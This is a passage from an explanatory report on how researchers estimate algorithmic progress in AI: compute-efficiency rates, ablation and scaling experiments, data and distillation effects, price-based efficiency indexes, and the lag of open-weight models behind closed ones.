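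Mertens and colleagues estimate that some developers get up to 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers do. Efficiency also varies within companies. After adjusting for developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

However, their equation allows for differences between developers and still gives progress of about 3.5 times a year, so a full ninefold correction looks too large, at least for recent years. The question remains open because the equation assumes that each developer's advantage stays constant, and differences between the same developer's models could still bias the estimate. Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. The alternative is to find something that changed developers' compute budgets without affecting their methods.

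### Catch-up and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress, which is harder to define, concerns how far improved methods raise the highest capability developers can reach with a given amount of compute.

The difference affects which comparison an analyst should make. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI and lead author of both language-model papers above, describes two options in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*. The first measures how much less compute 2024 methods need to match a 2020 model. Analysts can estimate this quantity, called catch-up, from released models. The second measures how much more compute 2020 methods would need to match a 2024 model. Nobody has trained 2020-style models that large, so researchers have to extrapolate from small ones.

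Catch-up may be faster because, once a strong model exists, other developers can distill it into smaller ones. They also know the capability is achievable, and they may learn how the first developer did it. The first model to reach a level may also have been inefficient. Grok 3 probably was, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a similar score about a week later with far less compute.

In data from Mertens and colleagues, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after adjusting for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included. If these falls took two years, the yearly factors were 7 and 89, compared with 3.5 for shared progress. For the best models, by contrast, greater compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance.

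However, if extra compute brings smaller and smaller gains at the frontier, a new method that raises capability there could be worth a great deal of compute. Scher is unsure how strong this effect is on practical tasks.

Scher's estimate of 20 times a year measures catch-up, so it suits questions such as how soon a smaller company could match today's best model. Using it to forecast the frontier would probably overstate progress. Whether an estimate is meant to measure catch-up or frontier progress also determines which models belong in the data. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main 2025 estimate to isolate the effect of each model's own training compute. Scher included them because developers who are catching up do use existing models.

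### Post-training and Ho's overall estimate

None of these studies accounts properly for post-training. The 2024 paper leaves it out by design. The later ones use benchmark scores that include its benefits, but their compute figures mostly cover pre-training. Suppose an older model used 10^25 FLOP, all for pre-training, and an equally capable new one used 2 × 10^24 for pre-training and another 2 × 10^24 for post-training. The reduction in compute is fivefold if only pre-training is counted, but 2.5-fold if post-training is included.

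Scher believes that post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for most models in his data, which would make the error small. The error could be much larger for newer models such as Grok 4. Reasoning models also use some of the compute apparently saved in training when they run.

Separate estimates for post-training are rough. Epoch AI lists one study that found most individual techniques gave gains equivalent to 5 to 30 times more training compute, and another that found a gain of about 10 times for early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests. These are one-time gains, not yearly rates. Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3 times a year without explaining it. Multiplying that by a pre-training factor of 3 would give 9 times a year overall.

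Ho's best guess is 10 times a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He reached it by judgment rather than calculation. Different methods all suggest that the compute needed falls severalfold each year, and he doubts that this is a coincidence. He also considered a direct comparison between GPT-3 and OpenAI's later gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same training compute but did much better on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Epoch inferred progress of 2 to 5 times a year from the usual relationship between compute and MMLU scores. Amodei's figure and the figures AI companies have reported for image recognition are also evidence of rapid progress.

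Ho became slightly more skeptical of fast progress because developers can tune models to benchmarks, but he couldn't say how large that effect was. He stresses that his estimate could easily change. At a rate of 10 times a year, the compute needed for a given capability halves every 3.6 months. At the ends of his interval, it halves every 12 months or every 2.1 months.

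## Finding out where the efficiency gains come from

A rate of progress calculated from released models doesn't show which changes produced it. At Anson Ho's best guess of 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet Ho, writing for Epoch AI, points out that the two models' designs aren't that different. Researchers' two main explanations are a few inventions that save more compute in larger training runs, and better training data.

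### Removing one innovation at a time

In an ablation experiment, researchers replace one part of a modern model with an older version, retrain the model, and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. If the modern model needs 10^15 FLOP and the altered one needs 1.5 × 10^15, the newer part has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 1.5.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran such experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a small, 3.6-million-parameter transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They tried several learning rates for each version, which control how far the weights move at each step, because an unsuitable rate could make an older part look worse than it is. The target was a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached.

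| Newer part | Older part | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them afterward | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a method for adjusting weights | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Less than 1.05 |

The combined gain is smaller than the separate gains multiplied together. Gundlach's team built a "retro" transformer with four older parts. The separate gains from updating those parts multiply to 3.55, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. The team also compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard design before transformers appeared in 2017. The separate gains multiply to 21.7 in this case, but the measured gain was 7.9. An old part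 probably performs worse among new parts than it did in its original model, so testing parts separately exaggerates their contributions.

The researchers took rough figures for other innovations from published studies: 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers, which split text into tokens. The total is

7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 = 76

Ho and colleagues' 2024 study implied a gain of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, so a factor of 290 remained unexplained.

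### Gains that grow with compute

The missing factor could come from scale-dependent innovations, whose savings increase with training compute. To look for them, the MIT team trained transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million. It then fitted a curve to the best results of each design:

L − 1.9 = a × C^(−k)

L is the loss, C is training compute, and 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can eliminate. The exponent k, which measures how quickly loss falls as compute grows, was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. It was 0.089 for the retro transformer, so the innovations since 2017 that this model left out hardly changed k.

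If a transformer reaches some loss with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, to reach the same loss. The ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.5 times for every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

The team has revised its measurements since the first version of the paper. The table extends a straight line through each version's two measurements, on logarithmic scales, to the compute of a large modern training run:

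| Version | Gain at 10^15 FLOP | Gain at about 3 × 10^16 | Extended to 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 6.3 | 26 | 13,600 |
| Current | 7.9 | 29 | 9,000 |

Both measured gains rose slightly in the revision, but the extrapolated gain fell by a third because the trend line became less steep. According to Epoch AI, the earlier version gave a total gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP when the other innovations were included. That seems to match the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 study, but Ho calls the extrapolation "heroic" because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, five orders of magnitude lower.

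The researchers estimate a total gain of 3,360 by 2023. To test how much this depends on the slope, they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. With the loss at 10^16 FLOP held at its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they let that loss change too, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The LSTM's slope is also less certain than the transformer's, since developers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and few have tried to scale LSTMs. Better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

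The experiments are good evidence that transformers improved relative to LSTMs as compute grew, at least at small scales, but they only weakly support any particular estimate of the total efficiency gain at the scale of a modern training run.

### The Chinchilla correction

The second scale-dependent change was a better way to divide compute between parameters and data. Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into parameters. In 2022 the Chinchilla study, by Hoffmann and colleagues, found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate.

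*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculates the saving from Chinchilla's formula for loss:

L = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69

For a budget of 10^23 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens. The formula gives that model a loss of 2.12. The best split of the same budget is about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens, with a loss of 2.00. A model with the best split could reach 2.12 with 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, so the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of 7.3. At 10^20 FLOP the reduction is only a factor of 1.2, because the two rules give similar results at the scales Kaplan's team had tested.

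The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022. For many models, nobody outside the company knows how the developer chose the balance.

The paper combines these results for a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its figure for 2023. Because the gains multiply, each one's share of the total is a share of the logarithm:

| Change | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
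| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 16% |
| Scale-independent changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

The 2026 conference version gave a total of 6,930. The 2024 study's total of 22,000 is 6.5 times the current one, but the annual rates are closer. Spread evenly over 11 years, the current total is a gain of 2.1 times a year and the 2024 study's is 2.5 times.

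Scale-dependent changes may matter even more than the table suggests. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later studies of mixture-of-experts models. One estimated a 7x efficiency gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20x gain at 10^20 FLOP, and both found that the gain grew with compute. The MIT paper assumes a constant 2x gain.

### Progress without new ideas

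Because some efficiency gains grow with compute, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which model an analyst uses as the baseline. Suppose a developer uses the same mixture-of-experts design every year and only buys more compute. If its compute grew at the historical rate, its advantage over an LSTM would increase by 63% a year, according to the MIT paper's extrapolation, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer would stay twofold. An analyst would therefore measure rapid algorithmic progress against the LSTM and none against the transformer.

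A statistical model that attributes efficiency gains to the passage of time would count that 63% as the result of new inventions. It would also overstate what a small developer can achieve. Using the paper's earlier figures, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold gain for developers whose compute grew along the historical trend with a 155-fold gain for anyone who stayed at 10^18 FLOP.

### The case for better data

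The MIT experiments measure how well a model predicts text, but users care more about whether it can solve problems. Better data can improve problem-solving without improving text prediction much. In *most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that better data explains much of the recent improvement. He notes that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, even though their architectures are almost the same. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, while Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tests developers care about.

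Millidge also points to spending. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, including questions and worked answers written by experts, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he estimates that most of it came from AI developers. Developers also pay for reinforcement-learning environments, such as replicas of websites and computer terminals where a model can practice tasks.

This is indirect evidence, because spending doesn't show how much compute the data saved. Millidge proposed testing this directly by training old and new model designs on old and new data, using the same compute each time. Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of this test in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe (from GPT-2 to OLMo-2) and one public dataset (from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb). They trained models on the combinations with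 up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The combined gain was again smaller than multiplication predicts. The product is 44, but the newest recipe with the newest data improved on the oldest pair by 1.57 times a year, or

1.57^6 = 15

The choice of benchmarks also affected the result. The Pile, which contains many scientific papers, legal opinions and computer programs, did worse than the older OpenWebText dataset, probably because the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in everyday English. A coding test might have reversed the order. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, expert-written data or reinforcement learning, which are central to Millidge's argument.

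The advantage of carefully selected data may also shrink as models grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filtered it in five ways. The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the text. A model with 15 million parameters did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the full sample. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the full sample beat all five after enough passes through the data. Larger models even benefited from extra web pages with their words shuffled.

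Mohri and colleagues predict that a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl could be more useful unfiltered than filtered once training compute reaches about 10^30 FLOP. That is 2,000 times the compute of Grok 4, so filtering should still help today's developers. However, a saving from filtering measured at 10^19 FLOP probably overstates the saving in a much larger run.

Data created for a particular task may behave differently. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning works better at larger scales, because a model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from success, but it found no conclusive measurements. Capabilities improved in the year before Ho wrote, without much growth in training compute. He counts this in favor of the data explanation, because scale-dependent inventions can't produce larger savings unless compute grows.

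### How distillation distorts the estimates

Distillation makes a model look efficient because analysts usually count only the compute used to train the student model, and leave out the compute used to train the larger teacher. DistilBERT took 3% of BERT's training compute, which looks like a 33-fold saving, but a developer that had to train BERT first would use 103% of BERT's compute in total.

The saving becomes real when the teacher has other uses. If T is the teacher's training compute, S is the student's, and the developer trains n students, the compute per student is

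S + T / n

With T = 100, S = 3 and ten students, each student takes 13 units of compute, 7.7 times less than training BERT. With a hundred students, each takes 4 units, or 25 times less. These figures exclude the compute needed to run the teacher.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested the same trade-off on models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. It found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or will be used again. Even then, ordinary training gives a loss at least as low once the student's data or compute passes a threshold that rises with the student's size. A stronger teacher can also produce a worse student, because the student can't imitate it well.

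Distillation needs an existing teacher model, so it affects catch-up estimates more than frontier ones. To measure improvements in methods, an analyst would need to leave out distilled models or add a share of the teacher's compute to the student's. Both corrections are hard when developers don't disclose which teacher models they used. For example, Ho thinks OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5.

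Distillation and synthetic data can't explain all the measured progress. Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude models that relied on them and still found very fast progress.

### Comparing the small-scale estimates

Steven Byrnes, who stresses that he is no expert on training language models, tried to sort the gains by source in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, improvements in the core learning method have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. He counts data separately, along with techniques for handling long texts, software that uses chips more fully, and changes such as reasoning that add new abilities.

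He checked this division against nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat cost $73, a reduction of about 600 times in seven years. Byrnes suggests that the reduction could consist of

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning methods) × 2.5 (better use of chips) × 8 (data) = 600

These factors are guesses that fit the total, so they don't confirm his account. Only the learning methods and the data reduce the number of operations. Together they reduce it by a factor of 40, or 1.7 per year.

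The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The data are fixed, so contestants have to improve something else. Compared with GPT-2, the records imply an efficiency gain of about 1.6 times a year from 2019 to 2026.

| Evidence | Methods, gain per year | Data, gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, 2019 to 2025 | 1.24 | 1.51 |
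| Byrnes's division of nanochat's gain | 1.26 | 1.35 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | 1.6 | Held fixed |

The speedrun's higher rate may come partly from tricks that suit only one model size. All three rates for methods are still well below the 2.8 times a year estimated in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study. In these three estimates, improvements to the transformer have saved compute slowly at small scales, but we can't tell from them whether scale or data accounts for the faster progress at larger scales.

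### An experiment that could decide

Larger versions of the existing experiments could separate the two explanations. The first step is to check the LSTM's slope. Extending the line through the MIT team's two current measurements gives a gain of about 270 for a transformer trained with 10^19 FLOP. An LSTM should therefore need

270 × 10^19 = 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP

to match it. At Grok 4's cost of $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, that is only $2,700 of computing. The real cost would be higher, because LSTMs process text one token at a time and use modern chips poorly. If the LSTM needed only 50 times as much compute as the transformer, the extrapolated totals would be far too high.

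The second step is to repeat Patel and Han's comparison at 10^22 FLOP. Their seven recipes and seven datasets make 49 combinations, so one run of each would take 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $490,000 at the same rate. Trying five model sizes for each would raise that to about $2.5 million. If the gain from newer recipes rose well above 3.7 while the gain from newer data fell below 12, scale-dependent methods would be the better explanation. If the gain from newer data did not fall, the case for data as the explanation would be much stronger.

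Such a test would also need to separate data quality from quantity. By the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^22 FLOP needs about 180 billion tokens. OpenWebText has only 9 billion, so a model would see the same text about 20 times. Researchers could compare equal-sized samples of each dataset as well as the full versions. They would also need to measure loss on a fixed set of text and performance on tests that the data's creators had not targeted, because the two explanations use different measures of progress.

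## Using prices to measure efficiency

Developers seldom publish the compute behind their models, but they post prices for using them. Customers usually pay more per token for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. These prices have to cover the cost of running the model, and the markup helps pay for building it. Prices therefore also reflect how efficiently a model runs, which the training estimates in the previous two sections leave out.

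### Splitting a price fall into its parts

If the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls, there are three possible reasons:

fall in price = hardware gain × algorithmic gain × fall in markup

Each term is a factor per year. The hardware gain comes from cheaper computing power. The algorithmic gain includes smaller models of equal quality, shorter answers, and software that uses more of each chip's capacity.

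The markup can be large. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on running models for users, so it could have cut its prices by a factor of 6.7 (1 / 0.15) without becoming more efficient and still covered that cost.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, reduce this problem by using open-weight models. Any cloud company can host such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Their method has four steps:

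1. Collect the lowest token prices on offer from April 2024 to November 2025, using archived pages from Artificial Analysis.
2. Multiply them by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's benchmark tests, which gives the cost of a benchmark run.
3. Drop every model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost.
4. Fit an equation to the remaining "best-value" models:

ln(cost of run) = a + b × ln(score / (1 − score)) + c × t

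Here t is time in years, and c is the yearly change in the logarithm of cost at a fixed score. Cost therefore falls by a factor of e^(−c) a year. For open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the factor is 4.602. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of a fixed amount of chip performance falls by 30% a year, a hardware gain of 1 / 0.70 = 1.429. The algorithmic gain is then

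4.602 / 1.429 = 3.22 times a year

On practice problems for the AIME mathematics competition, the same division gives 4.680 / 1.429 = 3.28. The 90% intervals are 1.5 to 6.8 for the science questions and 1.4 to 7.9 for mathematics.

### How firm is the threefold gain?

The hardware figure may contain a small mistake. Gundlach and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that performance per dollar rises 30% a year, which corresponds to a 23% fall in cost. Tadepalli also describes the hardware gain as about 1.3 times a year. Dividing by 1.3 gives an algorithmic gain of 3.5, and dividing by Epoch's newer figure of 1.49 gives 3.1, so the result stays close to 3.

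These hardware figures count only arithmetic, so memory could matter more. Epoch AI's inference index implies an extra gain of 77% a year for late 2026. If that had also applied during the study, hardware would have improved by a factor of 1.429 × 1.77 = 2.5, leaving an algorithmic gain of only 1.8. The correction is probably smaller for short exam questions.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate the fall in markups by comparing closed models with open-weight ones. A similar comparison, between all models and open-weight ones, gives different answers on the two benchmarks:

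| Benchmark | Yearly price fall, all models | Yearly price fall, open-weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 4.6× | 1.15 |
| AIME practice problems | 11.7× | 4.7× | 2.5 |

A developer charges the same price per token for science and mathematics, so falling markups should lower both costs by similar amounts. The difference between 1.15 and 2.5 suggests that something else contributes, such as faster progress in mathematics by closed developers. The intervals are wide, so the difference could also be due to chance.

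The choice of models matters even more. With every open-weight model included, the price of a fixed GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year. After the hardware adjustment, the algorithmic gain is a factor of 0.85, which would mean that models became less efficient. Gundlach and colleagues point out that developers also design models for speed and for abilities that these benchmarks don't test. The threefold gain therefore applies to the models that offer the best value for a particular task, not to the average model.

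The rate of price decline also depends on the GPQA Diamond score. Among models of all licenses, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest score band and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest.

The threefold estimate is close to the 2.8 times a year that Ho and colleagues found for training in 2024. Tadepalli gives the price-based estimate half the weight in a forecast of efficiency and splits the rest among three other measures. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a study of energy use that found a 3.1-fold gain from 2023 to 2025 after controlling for hardware. If that gain took two years, it was 1.8-fold a year, so the study supports the threefold estimate less than it first appears to.

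### Why the best models cost more to run

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running a benchmark on the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This is compatible with a falling price for a given score because the best score keeps rising. Suppose reaching this year's best score on a benchmark costs $100. A year later, the same score costs $20, but the new best model scores higher and needs 15 times as much inference, so running the benchmark on it costs $300.

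Some benchmark runs have become expensive. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Testing some models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, costs thousands of dollars.

Higher spending accounts for part of the apparent progress. Among best-value models, GPQA Diamond scores rose fast enough to take a model from 50% to 79% in a year. With the cost of running the benchmark held fixed, it would have reached only 66%. Holding cost fixed made less difference in mathematics and software. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improved those skills without directly raising inference costs.

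The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by making longer outputs useful. Users pay for the extra tokens every time they use the model, whereas a developer can spread the cost of training over all its users. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the burden is temporary, since the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

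That reply works for users who can wait, but anyone who always needs the newest capability keeps paying the higher price. The decline may also slow. Epoch notes that very small models may never have strong general abilities as agents, and that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle.

### Price per token and price per task

Buyers pay for tokens but care about finished work:

price per task = price per token × tokens per task

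The two prices can move in opposite directions. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Epoch AI puts the fall in cost at roughly threefold. Since the number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6, the price per token must have risen by a factor of about

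8.6 / 3 = 2.9

The cost of achieving this score fell threefold in eight months, a rate of 3^(12/8) = 5.2 times a year, even though token prices rose.

Epoch AI's best-known price series tracks the price of tokens. Epoch fitted a line through the cheapest models at each performance level, as Scher did with training compute. Across six benchmarks, prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. The median rose to 200 when Epoch excluded data from before January 2024. Epoch says the finding covers April 2023 to March 2025, although the earliest prices in the data are from 2021.

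The highest rates come from short periods. For example, GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 and $0.12 in December. Only four models make up this series. The fitted line falls from $11.09 to $0.21 in seven months, so the yearly factor is

(11.09 / 0.21)^(12/7) = about 900

Prices at this level fell 62-fold in seven months. The 900-fold yearly rate is an extrapolation that assumes they would have kept falling at the same pace.

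Epoch left reasoning models out of this analysis because they write many more tokens. It checked six of the trends against the cost of complete benchmark runs and found similar declines. Where the two measures differed most, the price per token fell by a factor of 400 a year and the cost per run by a factor of 200. In 2026, Epoch said the series was not ideal evidence for the cost of a given capability, partly because it omits reasoning models and partly because developers may have tuned cheap models to the benchmarks.

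### A price index for the whole market

Official statistics on software usually track the price of the same product over time. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applied this "matched-model" method to AI and found that prices per token fell by only 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. The method misses most of the improvement because developers tend to introduce better models at prices similar to those of older ones.

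Zhu therefore combined 64 benchmarks into a capability score and fitted

ln(price per token) = a + b × capability + month effect

The month effects track the price of a fixed level of capability. They fell by 0.51 log points a year, which means the price fell by a factor of 1.7, or 40%. The 95% interval for the annual fall is 10% to 59%.

The result changes considerably with the window:

| Window | Change in log price | Yearly factor |
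|---|---|---|
| January 2025 to August 2026 | −0.73 a year | 2.1× cheaper |
| January 2025 to July 2026 | −0.51 a year | 1.7× cheaper |
| February 2025 to July 2026 | −0.43 a year | 1.5× cheaper |
| January to July 2026 | +0.05 in total | No clear change |

The first version of the paper used the longest window. Zhu later dropped August 2026 because its prices came from live web pages, while all earlier months' prices came from archived copies. The 203 models with prices in both July and August had a median price change of zero, so the apparent fall in August came from the change of source.

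Half of the total decline came in two months, February and September 2025. DeepSeek-R1 contributed most in February, and the main new models in September were GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini. Because so much of the decline came in a few large steps, starting the measurement a month later visibly changes the average rate, and extrapolating that rate would be risky.

Zhu's first version also claimed that the price per completed task had stopped falling, but the revision withdraws this claim. Depending on the method and window, the estimated price per task rose by 0.31 or 0.79 log points a year or fell by 0.48, and every interval includes zero. Artificial Analysis had measured tokens per task only once for each model, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months.

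According to Zhu, Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI report that prices have fallen much faster, by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. They looked for the cheapest way to reach each performance level, considering different reasoning settings and token limits. Zhu's task data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's list of cheapest options, too few to confirm or refute their estimate.

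| Source | What it prices | Price fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens from the cheapest model at each level | 9–900×, median 50× |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach each level | About 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark runs on best-value models | 5.3× for science, 11.7× for mathematics |
| Zhu | Tokens across the whole market | 1.7×, or 1.4–2.4× with other statistical choices |

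Including expensive models does not fully explain Zhu's lower rate. Even the lowest token price fell by a factor of only 1.6 a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and by a factor of 2.3 among those above the 75th percentile. Zhu's later study period probably explains part of the difference, since Zhu found no clear decline in 2026 and the other price data mostly come from earlier years.

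### Where prices mislead

Sellers sometimes charge less than their costs to attract users. If a host charges its running cost one year and 25% below it the next, a threefold efficiency gain looks like a fourfold one (3 / 0.75 = 4). Gundlach and colleagues exclude models priced at zero, which they believe are promotions, but smaller subsidies are hard to detect. They also exclude price rises that occur when the cheapest host stops offering an old model, because the model has not become less efficient.

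Customers can pay less than the list price because developers discount repeated text, work that can wait, and large purchase commitments. If the average discount on a $10 list price grows from 10% to 40%, customers pay $6 instead of $9, but an index of list prices doesn't change. Zhu could not determine whether discounts had grown or shrunk. Even list prices can be ambiguous. Zhu found one new model at three different prices in the month of its release.

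Longer reasoning outputs cause the opposite problem to the FrontierMath example. If a new model's tokens cost half as much but it writes four times as many, the task costs twice as much. Analysts need new token counts whenever a model or its reasoning setting changes.

Training for particular benchmarks can make a cheap model look as capable as an expensive one when it is less useful in practice. To test how much this could matter, Zhu removed six benchmarks whose scores showed signs of such contamination. The ranking of models barely changed (rank correlation 0.998), but the estimated yearly fall in price shrank from 0.51 to 0.34 log points, and from 0.89 to 0.38 when Zhu treated the capability scores as exact. A price index depends on the distances between models' capability scores, which a rank correlation doesn't measure.

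## Measuring how far open-weight models lag

The best open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, and analysts measure the difference in two ways. The time lag is how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open models. The score gap is how many points separate the best open and closed models today. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the time lag at four months and the score gap at 8 points on its Capabilities Index (ECI). Other 2026 estimates of the lag range from about three to ten months, largely because they use different tests and different rules for deciding when an open model has caught up.

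### The procedure

1. Classify each model as open or closed, and record the date when its weights became available for download.
2. Choose a capability measure that covers enough models of both kinds.
3. For each date, find the best open score and the best closed score so far.
4. Subtract the open score from the closed score to get the score gap.
5. Find the last date on which the best closed score was no higher than today's best open score. The time since then is the time lag.

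Analysts have to classify individual models, rather than companies, as open or closed because some companies release both. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models but offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API, while OpenAI, whose main models are closed, has published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Some licenses allow any use and others forbid commercial use, so analysts also have to decide which ones count as open.

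These scores from Epoch's May 2026 table are enough for a worked example:

| Model | Access | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | November 18, 2025 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Closed | March 5, 2026 | 157.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | April 20, 2026 | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Closed | April 23, 2026 | 159.4 |

On April 23, the score gap was

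159.4 − 151.6 = 7.8 points

Closed models had passed Kimi K2.6's score when Gemini 3 Pro came out, 156 days earlier, so the time lag was 5.1 months.

The day before, the score gap was only 6.1 points, because GPT-5.4 Pro was still the best closed model. The time lag was almost the same on both days. A new closed model widens the score gap immediately but doesn't change the time lag, which depends on when closed models passed the open level. Between open releases, the lag grows by one day every day. Measuring the lag only on days when open models come out therefore gives a lower average than measuring it every day. For example, a model that is two months behind at release and remains the best open model for two months is three months behind on average over that period.

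### Estimates since 2024

Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that open-weight models lagged by roughly a year. Its best-known example was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which matched GPT-4 in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4's release. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that the lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

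The drop from roughly a year to 3.5 months does not show that open models began catching up much faster. GPT-4 led the ECI for an unusually long time, about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks. A lag measured from the matched model's release is therefore longer than one measured from when that model lost the lead. For Llama 3.1 405B, the lag is 16 months by the first method and less than five by the second.

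The same model can even have a measured lag of zero. In Epoch's October 2025 data, Llama 3.1 405B scored 128 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of July 2024, scored 130. Epoch treated this as a tie because the difference was within the margin of error.

Epoch's later estimate of four months, up from 3.5, is also weak evidence of a change. The October figure is an average over score levels and covers almost three years, while the May figure is an average over days from January 1 to May 28, 2026. Four months is also well inside the October interval. Epoch's list of its work on open models, which runs to the end of October 2026, has no newer estimate for the general index.

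*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) measures the lag using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It covers 324 open models, 23 of which set a new record for open models when they came out. On June 17, 2026, the best open model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It scored about the same as GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. The lag for record-setting models has ranged from 2.2 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro) to 9.8 months (DeepSeek V3). These lags are measured on the day each model came out, so an average over all days would be longer.

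Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated a lag of about 4.4 months by fitting trends to METR's time horizons, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report containing this estimate as partly advocacy.

The newest estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on December 3. On that day, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The lag for open models as a group was 93 days, because it is measured using only the best open model.

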